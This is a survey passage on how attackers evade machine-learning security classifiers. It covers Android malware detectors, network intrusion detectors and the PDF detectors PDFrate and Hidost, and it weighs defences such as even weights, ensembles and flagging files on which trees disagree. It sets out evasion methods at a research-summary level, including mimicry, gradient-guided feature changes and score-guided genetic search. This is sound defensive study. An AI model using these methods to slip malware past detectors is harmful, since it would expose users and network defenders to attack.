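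Demontis and colleagues used a dataset of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, and in each of ten runs they trained the classifiers on 30,000 randomly chosen apps. They compared the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM with an ensemble that averaged the scores of 50 linear SVMs. The ensemble combined bagging with random subspaces, so each SVM used 80% of the training apps and half the features. The main measure was the share of malware detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

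Without an attack, the ensemble detected the most malware, over 96%, followed closely by the ordinary SVM and then Sec-SVM. A white-box attacker reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% with two changes per app, but needed fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5. Sec-SVM was also more robust than the ensemble. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so averaging 50 classifiers made the weights more even, but limiting the weights of one classifier did so more effectively. Sec-SVM also kept its advantage when the attacker had to estimate the weights by training an imitation of the classifier on other apps.

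The number of changes may understate the benefit, because the limits also affected which changes the attacker chose. Against the ordinary SVM and the ensemble, the best changes mostly added features, such as a permission the app does not use. Against Sec-SVM, the attack tended to remove features. Removing a feature is usually harder, because the malware may need the code, and a mistake can stop the app from running. The simulated attacker could add features to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, but could not remove any. Demontis and colleagues also tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, but it detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

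Spreading the weight cannot help if the features no longer distinguish malware from benign apps. Demontis and colleagues found that after many changes, a malicious app's features could become almost identical to those of benign apps. No learning algorithm could then separate the two, whatever weights it used. The researchers therefore recommend looking for features that are harder to manipulate.

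### When even weights are the right defence

How useful even weights are depends on which changes are hard for the attacker to make. Demontis, Russu and colleagues explain this in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), using a result from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work even in the worst case. Under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand the worst possible disturbance of its training examples is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The kind of disturbance determines how the penalty measures size.

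When an attacker tries to minimise the total amount of change, as with spam and most malware, the appropriate penalty is on the largest weight. For yes-or-no features, this total is the number of features changed. An attacker who alters an image may instead prefer to change many pixels very slightly, minimising the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image. The appropriate penalty against that attacker depends on the squares of the weights, as in an ordinary SVM.

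Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested several penalties on spam emails described by 200 words and on PDF files described by 114 keyword counts. In both cases, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight was the most robust as the attacker changed more features. But almost all of its weights are nonzero, so it needs more memory and processing time than a filter with few nonzero weights. The researchers proposed a compromise that penalises both the largest weight and the sum of the weights' absolute values. This was reasonably robust and used far fewer features.

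They also measured evenness differently, as the average absolute weight divided by the largest. This gives 0.4 for the weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 1 for five equal weights. For the imaginary filter with 20 heavy words, it gives about 0.02, compared with 0.95 for Biggio and colleagues' measure. The new measure reflects the danger from a few heavy features much better, but it can also be misleading. In the PDF test, the compromise classifier scored lower for evenness than the ordinary SVM but was harder to evade. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. The measure treats all weights alike, so it does not account for this restriction.

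### A test with working apps

Demontis and colleagues counted changes to the list of features but did not build the altered apps. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a white-box attack that builds them, and tests it against both Drebin and Sec-SVM using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones. The copied code never runs, and the malware keeps working.

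As expected, the attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the ordinary SVM. But every altered app that the software managed to build evaded the classifier it targeted, whether Sec-SVM or the ordinary SVM. The results exclude apps on which the code-copying software crashed. Each copied piece of code usually adds several features, so the attacker may be able to add fifteen extra features by copying fewer than fifteen pieces of code.

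Sec-SVM also lost more accuracy here than in the original study. The researchers had chosen its weight limit so that the area under the full curve, a standard measure of overall performance, would fall by no more than 2%. Yet before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set (about 90%), while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 (69%). Part of this gap may come from the classifiers' thresholds, since the two counts are not matched for false positives.

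## One-class ensembles in network intrusion detection

The spam filters and Android malware detectors described so far learned from examples of both classes. A one-class classifier learns from only one, usually the legitimate class. It draws a boundary around the normal examples and rejects anything outside it. This suits network intrusion detection, where normal traffic is plentiful and examples of attacks are scarce. It can also catch new attacks.

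A one-class classifier might resist evasion better than a linear filter. With a linear filter, a spammer can offset suspicious words by adding innocent ones, however odd the resulting email looks. A one-class classifier can reject an email for being odd, so to get through, an attack has to look normal in every respect the classifier measures.

How difficult that is depends on what the classifier measures. PAYL, an intrusion detector that Wang and Stolfo introduced in 2004, looks at a packet's payload, the part that carries the data, and counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. It then calculates how far these frequencies are from normal:

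Δ = Σ |zᵢ − φᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), summed over the byte values i,

where zᵢ is the frequency of byte i in the payload, φᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that frequency in normal traffic, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if Δ exceeds a threshold. Fogla and colleagues, who included Perdisci and Lee, showed how to evade it with a "polymorphic blending attack", which substitutes and pads the bytes of an attack until their frequencies resemble those of normal traffic. This is a kind of mimicry attack, meaning an attack that imitates normal data.

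### Eleven views of the same payload

Counting sequences of bytes would give a fuller picture of normal traffic, but the 65,536 possible pairs and almost 17 million possible triples are too many to model reliably. Perdisci and colleagues therefore counted only pairs, but at different distances. In the text "INDEX", the adjacent pairs are IN, ND, DE and EX. With a gap of one byte, the pairs are ID, NE and DX. Their ensemble had eleven members, each using a different gap from zero to ten bytes. To reduce the number of features, an algorithm sorted the 65,536 pairs into 10 to 160 groups and added up the frequencies within each group.

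Each member was a one-class support vector machine, which accepts a payload z as normal if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ ‖xᵢ − z‖²) ≥ ρ.

The xᵢ are payloads from the training traffic, and the αᵢ are weights that the algorithm learns, most of them zero. Each exponential term is close to 1 if z resembles xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate controlled by γ. The threshold ρ depends on the fraction of training traffic the designer is willing to leave outside the boundary, which is roughly the expected false alarm rate. The ensemble accepted a payload if at least six of its eleven members accepted it.

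### Detection and false alarms

Perdisci and colleagues trained the ensemble on one day of requests to their department's web server and measured false alarms on the next four days, about 1.3 million packets. They tested detection with 18 attacks. Ten came from the internet, and one was an existing attack on Windows Media Services. The other seven were disguised versions of the Windows Media attack. A tool called CLET generated six of them, and the seventh was a polymorphic blending attack designed to evade a version of PAYL that counts adjacent pairs. They counted an attack as detected if at least one of its packets raised an alarm.

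| Detector | False alarm rate | Attacks detected | Attack packets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 17 of 18 | 69.1% |
| PAYL, single bytes | 5.70% | 18 of 18 | 73.8% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 0.018% | 17 of 18 | 96.0% |
| PAYL, adjacent pairs | 11.26% | 17 of 18 | 97.6% |
| Ensemble, 40 groups | 0.004% | 17 of 18 | 68.5% |
| Ensemble, 40 groups | 0.49% | 18 of 18 | 99.2% |

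Every detector that missed only one attack missed the blending attack. The ensemble caught it at a much lower false alarm rate than single-byte PAYL, but still raised false alarms on 0.49% of the test traffic, or about 1,600 a day from a single department's web server. At its stricter setting, the ensemble missed only the blending attack and raised about 12 false alarms a day.

Perdisci and colleagues also tried a single classifier that used PAYL's distance measure on adjacent pairs sorted into ten groups. It detected all 18 attacks at a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, so the table does not show that combining eleven members was what exposed the blending attack. They preferred the ensemble because an attacker could easily modify the blending attack to evade this one classifier. That is plausible, but they tested neither the modified attack nor one adapted to the ensemble. The experiment shows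 that a disguise made for one detector can fail against another, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how hard the ensemble is to evade.

They argue on theoretical grounds that evasion would take the attacker more work. To win the vote, the attacker has to fool six members, and the six with the smallest gaps use byte pairs that span at most seven bytes. An attack that reproduced the normal frequencies of all seven-byte sequences would therefore fool all six. Fogla and colleagues had proved that finding a perfect disguise by substituting bytes is NP-complete, and their approximate method becomes less likely to succeed as the sequences get longer.

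However, Perdisci and colleagues did not show that imitating seven-byte sequences is necessary to evade the ensemble, although it is sufficient. The attacker only has to bring the pair frequencies that six members measure close enough to normal, which means matching 240 numbers if each member uses 40 groups. This is probably harder than matching one member's 40 numbers, but could be much easier than imitating every seven-byte sequence.

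### McPAD on other networks

*McPAD* (Perdisci, Ariu, Giacinto and others, 2009) develops the design into a system called the "multiple classifier payload-based anomaly detector". The paper reports that the system is very accurate, with few false alarms, at detecting attacks that carry shellcode, the machine code an attacker wants the target to run. This includes attacks that disguise their code by re-encoding it. The claim for blending attacks is more cautious, with a relatively high detection rate reported "in some cases".

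Lecture slides from Stanford University say that McPAD can combine its members by taking the average, product, minimum or maximum of their probabilities, or by majority vote. Each probability measures how well a payload fits one member's model of normal traffic, and the system raises an alarm if the combined value is too low. Under the maximum rule, one high enough probability lets a payload through, so an attacker would have to fool only one member. A strict threshold could still make that difficult.

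In *N-Gram against the Machine*, Hadžiosmanović, Simionato and colleagues (2012) tested McPAD independently, using the settings its developers had found to work best, including the maximum rule. On web traffic, it flagged 87.8% of attack packets with a false alarm rate of 0.33%. On the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers, it detected all seven attacks, but its false alarm rate was at least 19% whatever settings they chose. At the network's average of 22 packets a second, that is about four false alarms a second. The researchers considered one a minute the most that a person could check.

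They attributed the failure to the variety of the traffic, which can contain almost any kind of file, and to McPAD's approximate description of it. Anagram, a single model that records which three-byte sequences occur in normal traffic, detected the same seven attacks with false alarms on only 0.02% of packets. McPAD did much better on the short, repetitive messages of an industrial control network, where it detected 157 of 163 attacks at a false alarm rate of about 0.044%. Even there, Anagram detected as many attacks with far fewer false alarms. The attacks were publicly known and nobody had adapted them to either system, so the results show that the ensemble raised more false alarms but do not test whether it resists evasion.

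One way to deal with varied traffic is to model each kind separately. *Intrusion detection in computer networks by a modular ensemble of one-class classifiers* (Giacinto and Roli, 2008) proposed a module for each group of similar network services, with its own alarm threshold. This may reduce false alarms, but if each packet goes only to the module for its service, the attacker still needs to evade only one model.

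### Autoencoders

Many newer one-class detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal data and reconstruct it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests an attack. *Kitsune* (2018) introduced an ensemble of autoencoders for network traffic. It groups related features, gives each group to a separate autoencoder, and passes the errors to a final autoencoder that produces the overall score. It divides the work this way to train faster and use less memory, according to *TAD* (2022), a later study of attacks on intrusion detectors.

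Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied an attack that changes only the time between packets. The attack lowered a single autoencoder's error when they fed the altered data directly to the autoencoder. But when they saved the data as packets, rounding the times to whole microseconds raised the error almost to its original level.

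As a defence, Bunzel and Siwakoti added a second autoencoder that examines only the timing, so traffic has to pass both. The second autoencoder flagged 1,323 of 1,342 altered stretches of traffic and raised one false alarm on 1,342 unaltered ones. However, this test used the saved packets, many of which the first autoencoder might have caught. The simulated attacker also did not know about the second autoencoder, and Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who did could do better.

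### Combining one-class and two-class members

One-class classifiers do not use what is already known about attacks. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) combines them with an ordinary two-class classifier because the two kinds tend to fail on different inputs.

Suppose normal web requests are between 100 and 900 bytes long and at most 10% of their bytes are unusual. A known 500-byte attack has 200 unusual bytes, or 40%. A two-class classifier might learn to flag any request with more than 25% unusual bytes. The attacker can evade it by adding 500 ordinary bytes, which lowers the share to 20%. A one-class classifier trained on normal requests would still reject the padded attack, because it is too long and has too many unusual bytes. Padding alone could never make the attack look normal, because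 it would have to be at least 2,000 bytes long to bring the share down to 10%, and normal requests are no longer than 900 bytes.

The two-class classifier fails here because its training minimises mistakes on the examples it has, and none of them are 1,000-byte requests. The label it gives to such requests therefore doesn't affect how many mistakes it makes in training. Regions without examples are vast when there are many features. With 500 words that can each be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible emails, and any training set covers almost none of them.

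Suppose another known attack is 850 bytes long and has 9% unusual bytes. Each value is within its normal range, so a one-class classifier may accept the attack, even if hardly any normal request has both values. A two-class classifier trained on examples of this attack can learn to flag the combination.

Biggio and colleagues' system has three base classifiers: a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier trained on legitimate data, and another trained on malicious data. Each scores the input. A final one-class classifier, trained only on the scores of legitimate examples, checks whether the combination of scores is normal. A majority vote would be less secure because it would accept the padded request by two to one. The two-class classifier accepts the request, and so does the classifier trained on malicious data, because the request no longer resembles the known attacks. The final classifier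 can reject it because normal requests do not produce that combination of scores.

### Tests on spam and PDF malware

Biggio and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 emails from the TREC 2007 corpus, described by 500 words, and on 2,000 PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. They used half of each data set for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times with different random divisions. The white-box attacker followed the gradient of the whole system, including the final classifier, and could change a limited number of words in each email. In the PDF files, the attacker could only add keywords. A second attacker trained a substitute model on a fifth as much data, labelled with the target's answers. (Sethi and colleagues later compared one-class and two-class models against attackers who probe them.)

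The measure was the average share of malicious inputs detected at false positive rates up to 1%. On unaltered spam, the combined system performed about as well as the two-class classifier, while the one-class classifiers detected very little spam. They could not separate spam from legitimate email with so many features and such a low limit on false positives. When the attackers changed words, the two-class classifier's detection rate dropped sharply, while the combined system's fell more slowly.

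When there was no attack, the combined system was slightly less accurate on PDF files than the two-class classifier, but under attack it did clearly better than any of the separate classifiers. The one-class classifiers outperformed the two-class classifier once the attacker had added enough keywords. These results held for both attackers.

This is stronger evidence than the network experiments provide, because the attacks targeted each system specifically. Still, the attack may have been weaker against the combined system. Its final classifier uses the same kind of exponential terms as the members of Perdisci and colleagues' ensemble, and these are almost flat far from the legitimate examples, so the gradient there does little to guide the attack. Biggio and colleagues suggested starting the attack from several points, which can help, but a search that gets stuck may still make a classifier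 look harder to evade than it is.

### A later test on altered photographs

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) used the same design in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* to detect resizing, median filtering and contrast enhancement in photographs. They used 7,997 uncompressed photographs and described each by 686 statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Their white-box attacker could always evade the detector eventually, so they compared how much the attack had to distort the image. They concluded that the combined system was more secure than a two-class classifier.

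Some of that security may come from how strictly the system was tuned. Barni and colleagues treated a missed manipulation as four times as serious as a false alarm when tuning the one-class members, and nine times as serious for the final classifier. This shrinks the region the system accepts as genuine, so an attacker has to change an image more to get inside it.

The combined system was only slightly less accurate than the two-class classifier. On unattacked images, the area under the curve was 0.99 for the combined system and 1 for the two-class classifier, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the one-class members. The one-class members' weakness was clearer when Barni and colleagues compressed the images as JPEG files, an ordinary change that none of the classifiers had seen in training. At the strongest compression they tried, the one-class members correctly judged whether an image had been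 resized 71% and 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the combined system and 90% for the two-class classifier.

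## PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDF files

So far, the people who tested an ensemble were mostly its designers. Outsiders could also test PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files developed by Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University. From September 2012, anyone could upload a file to its website and see the resulting score. In *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012), Smutz wrote that he had worked on the research since 2009 and had refined the techniques until they were "very effective in real operations". Several research groups then tried to evade PDFrate.

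### Features and trees

A malicious PDF file typically exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. In *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, Smutz and Stavrou (2012) based PDFrate on the observation that malicious files tend to resemble one another and differ from ordinary documents, whatever flaw they exploit. Many contain the attack and almost nothing else. PDFrate therefore describes a file by 202 features of its structure and metadata instead of looking for particular exploits. These features include the number of fonts, the number of JavaScript markers, the total number of pixels in the file's images and the number of characters in the author's name.

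PDFrate extracts these features by searching the file's raw bytes for text patterns, without parsing the document's structure. This is fast and works even on malformed files that more thorough parsers can't process, but PDFrate may count things that a PDF reader would ignore.

A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that classifies by majority vote. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training examples and chooses each of its tests from a new random subset of the features. The method thus combines bagging with something close to the random subspace method. PDFrate uses 1,000 trees and considers 43 features for each test. Its score is the percentage of trees that vote "malicious", and the website shows this score instead of a verdict.

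Smutz and Stavrou trained the forest on 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and tested it on 100,000 files from a university network. The forest detected more than 99% of the malicious files, with a false positive rate of 0.2% or less. In a comparison of learning algorithms, it had an error rate of 0.19%, against 17% for an SVM. Much of that gap probably came from how they set up the SVM, because other researchers later reached 98.7% accuracy with an SVM on the same collection, using only two thirds of the features.

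### Why it seemed hard to evade

The forest has many trees that draw on many features, so an attacker who disguises a few features should leave plenty of trees unaffected. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot easily give every feature the value they want. For example, lengthening the author's name makes the file larger and shifts the relative positions of everything after it. Finally, a forest has no gradient that an attacker could follow to evade detection.

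Smutz and Stavrou also simulated an attacker who knew the typical values of the six most informative features in benign files and gave malicious files similar values. This severely reduced detection. They then altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way, so that the forest learned to rely less on those six features, and detection recovered. They concluded that the classifier resisted imitation "even with knowledge of the document features, classification method, and training set".

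That conclusion was too strong. The simulated attacker used only a small part of this knowledge, and the experiment changed lists of feature values, not actual files. It also tested the retrained forest against the same attack used to retrain it.

### An attack on the public service

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate through its website. They distinguished three things an attacker might know: the features, the training data and the classification algorithm. All four of their simulated attackers knew about the features, because it is hard to tell what to change otherwise. This knowledge was incomplete, since Smutz and Stavrou had described only 135 of the 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov's software could change only 68, and it could increase but not decrease 33 of those.

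Attackers who did not know the training data substituted a different collection of 10,000 files, and those who did not know the algorithm trained an SVM instead of a random forest. All of them prepared the attack offline on their substitute classifier and submitted only the finished files to PDFrate.

The software added material that affects PDFrate's counts but that PDF readers skip, so the malicious part of the file stayed intact. Šrndić and Laskov used a separate analysis service to check that the altered files were still malicious.

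They tried two ways of choosing the new feature values. In the mimicry attack, the attacker gives a malicious file the values of a benign one as far as possible, repeats this with 30 benign files, and keeps the result that scores lowest on the stand-in. The other attack follows the gradient of the stand-in's score, plus a term that moves the file towards regions where benign files are common. This attack works with the SVM as the stand-in but not with a forest.

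Because the features depend on one another, neither attack could produce its exact target values. In one example, the gradient attack's target was a file with a negative size and an author name that was zero characters long but contained 11 characters. The software changed each feature separately and accepted the resulting values, which were usually close enough.

Šrndić and Laskov started from 100 malicious files already in PDFrate's training data, which should have made evasion harder. All but three scored 100% before the attack.

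| What the attacker knew | Stand-in | Attack | Median score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | SVM, other data | Mimicry | 42% |
| Features | SVM, other data | Gradient | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | Forest, other data | Mimicry | 37% |
| Features and training data | SVM, same data | Mimicry | Between 28% and 42% |
| Features and training data | SVM, same data | Gradient | 29% |
| All three | Forest, same data | Mimicry | 28% |

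At a 50% threshold, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every attack except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features.

### How little the stand-in cost the attacker

The attacker with the most knowledge achieved a median score only 6 percentage points lower than the gradient attack by an attacker who knew nothing but the features. The SVM behind that gradient attack was a poor imitation of PDFrate. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it labelled more than a quarter of the 100 attack files as benign before anyone had changed them. A stand-in can evidently be useful without agreeing with the target on most files, as long as changes that lower its score also tend to lower the target's. (Later studies of substitute models examine when this happens.)

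A substitute forest trained on different data made the attack look more successful than it was. It gave the altered files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When the substitute was trained on PDFrate's own data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%, even though the substitute lacked a third of the features and had its own random trees.

Šrndić and Laskov also tested Smutz and Stavrou's remedy of adding altered examples to the training data. It worked if the defender had anticipated the attack. A forest trained to resist Smutz and Stavrou's attack had no protection against the mimicry attack, which reduced its accuracy to below 10%. Smutz and Stavrou's attack itself hardly worked on real files, because only five of the ten most important features could be changed and changing one disturbed the others.

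The forest did make some difference. When Smutz and Stavrou later repeated the gradient attack, an SVM gave the altered files an average probability of 8.9% of being malicious. PDFrate scored such files at around 30%, which means that about 300 of its 1,000 trees still voted "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov listed multiple classifier systems among the possible defences, and said they had been unable to design an optimal attack on a random forest, a problem that other researchers later solved.

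### Treating disagreement as a warning

Smutz and Stavrou built their reply on those remaining votes. Under majority voting, a file that 30% of the trees consider malicious gets the same verdict as one that no tree considers malicious. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, proposed a third answer, "uncertain", for files on which the trees disagree. They defined the mutual agreement of an ensemble as

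A = 2 · |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of members that vote "malicious". A is 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. In most of their experiments, the detector answered "uncertain" if A was below 0.5, which means that between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious".

In a forest of 20 trees, 18 votes for "malicious" give a v of 0.9 and an A of 0.8, so the answer is "malicious". Four such votes give a v of 0.2 and an A of 0.6, so the answer is "benign". Seven give a v of 0.35 and an A of 0.3, so the new rule marks the file as uncertain, whereas an ordinary vote would classify it as benign by 13 to 7.

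The idea relies on the trees disagreeing about files unlike their training examples. Near those examples, all the trees have similar evidence and usually agree. Far from them, the trees have to extrapolate, and they do so differently because each has learned from different examples and features. The forest will still confidently classify a good enough imitation of a benign file as benign, as Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge.

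They recreated Šrndić and Laskov's attacks with the same 100 files and submitted the results to PDFrate:

| What the attacker knew | Attack | Score below 50% | Still "benign" under the new rule | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Mimicry | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Features | Gradient | 99 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and algorithm | Mimicry | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and training data | Mimicry | 74 | 10 | 90 |
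| Features and training data | Gradient | 99 | 4 | 95 |
| All three | Mimicry | 95 | 33 | 67 |

An ordinary majority vote would have missed between 72 and 99 of the 100 files. When the detector could also answer "uncertain", it missed at most 10, except when the attacker knew everything.

The attacker's knowledge also matters more under this rule. Attacks using the SVM stand-in pushed almost every file's score below 50%, but rarely below 25%. Having both the right algorithm and the right data helped considerably in reaching the lower score. The small disadvantage of using a stand-in in the 2014 study therefore depends partly on how low the score has to go.

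### What the extra answer costs

If somebody investigates every uncertain file, the rule has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 25%. Some of the improvement therefore comes simply from flagging more files, which also produces more false positives.

Treating uncertain files as malicious added few false positives in this case. PDFrate's website also offered a forest trained on more than 100,000 university files, and the exact composition of this training set was secret. At a threshold of 50%, this forest flagged 0.15% of the benign files in a test set of 100,000 files from a real network. Including uncertain files raised the figure to 0.51%. For files that an attacker with full knowledge had prepared against the Contagio forest, the same step reduced successful evasion from 84% to 7%. A single SVM would have gained much less from a lower threshold, because the gradient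 attack had already pushed its scores down to about 9%. This supports using an ensemble, at least against attackers who do not aim for unanimous votes.

An operator would still have to examine 455 uncertain benign files in the test set. The forest confidently identified all 273 malicious files, so in ordinary traffic every uncertain file was a false alarm. The operator would be doing this work to guard against attackers who might seldom appear.

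The Contagio forest left more files uncertain, 1,611 benign and 19 malicious. Smutz and Stavrou then took a separate set of 10,000 network files, added the 200 that the forest had labelled uncertain or malicious to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained the forest. This reduced the number of uncertain benign files in the test set to 209, or about 0.2%. Adding all 10,000 files reduced it only a little further, to 182. Disagreement among the trees is thus a good guide to which files an analyst should examine, whether or not anyone is attacking.

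### Attacks that the features miss

Davide Maiorca and colleagues had developed a different attack on PDFrate, called reverse mimicry. It hides malicious content in a benign file and changes as little else as possible, instead of making a malicious file look benign. Smutz and Stavrou tested three versions with 100 files each. The Contagio forest confidently classified 200 of the 300 files as benign, so disagreement among its trees was a poor warning of this attack.

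The university forest did much better. It accepted none of the files with an embedded program or an injected script, but it accepted 81 of the 100 in which the attackers had hidden a complete malicious PDF. The hidden document was compressed, and PDFrate did not decompress it, so none of the 202 features described it. More trees could not have helped, since they would all have lacked the same information. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document and tested it separately, the two forests gave it scores of 97.6% and 100%. They point out that organisations usually run PDFrate with software that unpacks files first.

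Disagreement can also reveal unfamiliar malware. Smutz and Stavrou built a random forest for Drebin's Android data and tested it on malware families left out of training. On average, it labelled 75.2% of each family uncertain and another 8.2% malicious, whereas Drebin's linear SVM detected 50.6%. However, the comparison favours the forest, because it labelled almost 5% of benign apps uncertain or malicious, while the SVM's false positive rate was 1%.

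### Feature bagging in an SVM ensemble

A forest randomises both the training examples and the features. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs to find out which kind of randomisation makes disagreement informative, and tested them with the files from the gradient attacks. They counted an attack file as detected if the ensemble classified it as "malicious" or "uncertain".

An SVM ensemble that bagged only the training examples detected none of the attack files, whether each SVM had an eighth of the examples or all of them. All the members used the same features, and the attack evaded them in the same way. When each SVM instead had all the training examples but only a random 10% of the features, the ensemble detected 99 of the 100 files from the attacker who knew only the features, and 92 of those from the attacker who also had the training data.

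The share of features had to be just right:

| Features per SVM | Benign files correctly identified | Attack files detected, features known | Attack files detected, training data also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| 7.5% | 41 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 10% | 93 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| 12.5% | 94 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

With fewer features, the ensemble could not recognise benign files, so its high detection rate meant little. With slightly more features, its members agreed again and the ensemble no longer protected against evasion. Even at the best setting, it classified 7% of benign files as uncertain, far more than the forest did in real traffic.

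These results agree with Biggio and colleagues' finding that random subspaces helped SpamAssassin but bagging did not. Smutz and Stavrou explain that an attacker can fool one classifier by imitating benign files in some features, but has to imitate them much more completely to fool many classifiers that each use a few features.

They also say that feature bagging makes this kind of gradient attack infeasible because it leaves no single predictable boundary, but the experiment does not establish this. The attack files were generated against a single SVM with all the features, and nobody adapted them to the ensemble. Votes have no useful gradient, but each SVM also produces a smooth score, and an attacker who knew the ensemble's members could follow the gradient of their average score.

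### A search guided by the score

*Automatically Evading Classifiers*, by Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) of the University of Virginia, describes an attack that needs neither a stand-in nor a gradient. It was presented at the same conference as Smutz and Stavrou's defence. The attack uses genetic programming, a search method that imitates evolution. The program makes random changes to the structure of a malicious PDF file, sometimes using parts from benign files. It opens each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check whether the malware still works, and submits it to the classifier for a score. It keeps the working variants with the best scores and changes them again, until the classifier accepts one as benign or the search reaches its limit.

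Xu and colleagues tried this on two targets. The first was Šrndić and Laskov's imitation of PDFrate, which has 1,000 trees and the 135 documented features. Xu's team used the imitation to avoid overloading the public website. The second was Hidost, a single nonlinear SVM whose features record which kinds of object a PDF file contains and where they sit in its structure. Šrndić and Laskov had considered Hidost difficult to evade in 2013.

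They used 500 malicious files, selected from almost 11,000 mainly because their behaviour was reproducible in the virtual machine. For every file, the search found a working variant that evaded PDFrate, and it did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate (less than six days in total) and about 5 minutes per file for Hidost. Most of that time was spent checking that the malware still worked. The computer could run 1,000 of these checks an hour, so the search ran fewer than 300 per file for PDFrate.

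PDFrate and Hidost use different features, and Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty to these features, so the result does not show that the forest was three times as secure as the single SVM. Removing an object from a file directly removes the corresponding feature in Hidost, but its effect on PDFrate's counts and positions is less predictable.

Inserting a single page was enough to evade PDFrate for 155 of the 500 files. In one example, adding ordinary pages to a file changed 25 features at once and reduced its score from 99.8% to 43%. The number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70, was the most influential feature. Malware authors rarely include text, so the forest had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware. The dependence between features had been an obstacle for Šrndić and Laskov's attackers, but it was an advantage here. An attacker who only wants a lower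 score does not need to control each feature, and benefits if one edit moves many of them in the right direction.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether variants that evaded one detector would evade the other. For 388 of the 500 files, the variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, although the search never used PDFrate's score. The variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. Running both detectors and raising an alarm if either flagged a file would therefore stop nearly all attacks designed for PDFrate alone, but an attacker who targeted Hidost would evade both more than three quarters of the time.

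### Disagreement and score-guided search

Neither team tested the "uncertain" answer against this search. Xu and colleagues' program stopped once a variant scored below 50%, which they counted as a success. The example with a score of 43% would be uncertain under Smutz and Stavrou's rule. Xu and colleagues' 100% success rate therefore does not show whether the search can defeat disagreement detection. Smutz and Stavrou's results do not show this either, because their attacks did not use PDFrate's score as a guide.

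The attacker could adapt by running the search until the score falls below 25%. Some files would take longer, and some searches might fail. Against the original threshold, 15 short sequences of changes were enough for 400 of the files, but the other 100 required sequences of 48 to 354 changes. Xu and colleagues found that these 100 files tended to have the highest scores at the start. A lower target might make many more files as difficult.

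PDFrate also helps such an attacker by publishing the percentage of votes. Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding exact scores, and Xu and colleagues agree that this would make their search much harder and perhaps infeasible. But they doubt it would stop an attacker who can guess what kinds of features the detector uses, because that attacker could run the search on an imitation of the detector. Openly reporting a file as "uncertain" would also still show the attacker that it is partway to evasion.

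### Later PDF detectors

Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the training or the features rather than add members to the ensemble. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) treats a PDF file as a tree of objects and trains a classifier to withstand every change of certain kinds, such as inserting or deleting one branch of the tree. A mathematical check then counts how many of 3,416 malicious test files provably cannot evade the classifier through such changes. This guarantee is stronger than surviving a particular attack, but it covers only those kinds of change. The researchers present the method as a way to make evasion take more effort and accept that ruling it out entirely is extremely hard.

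Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, report that this classifier withstood only about half of the attacks in a test without such a limit. They also discuss a detector by Tong and colleagues, which resists evasion better by focusing on features that malware needs to function, but flags 4.96% of benign files. Both approaches start from features like those of PDFrate and Hidost, and Liu and colleagues consider such features too superficial for any training method to make secure. Xu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2016.

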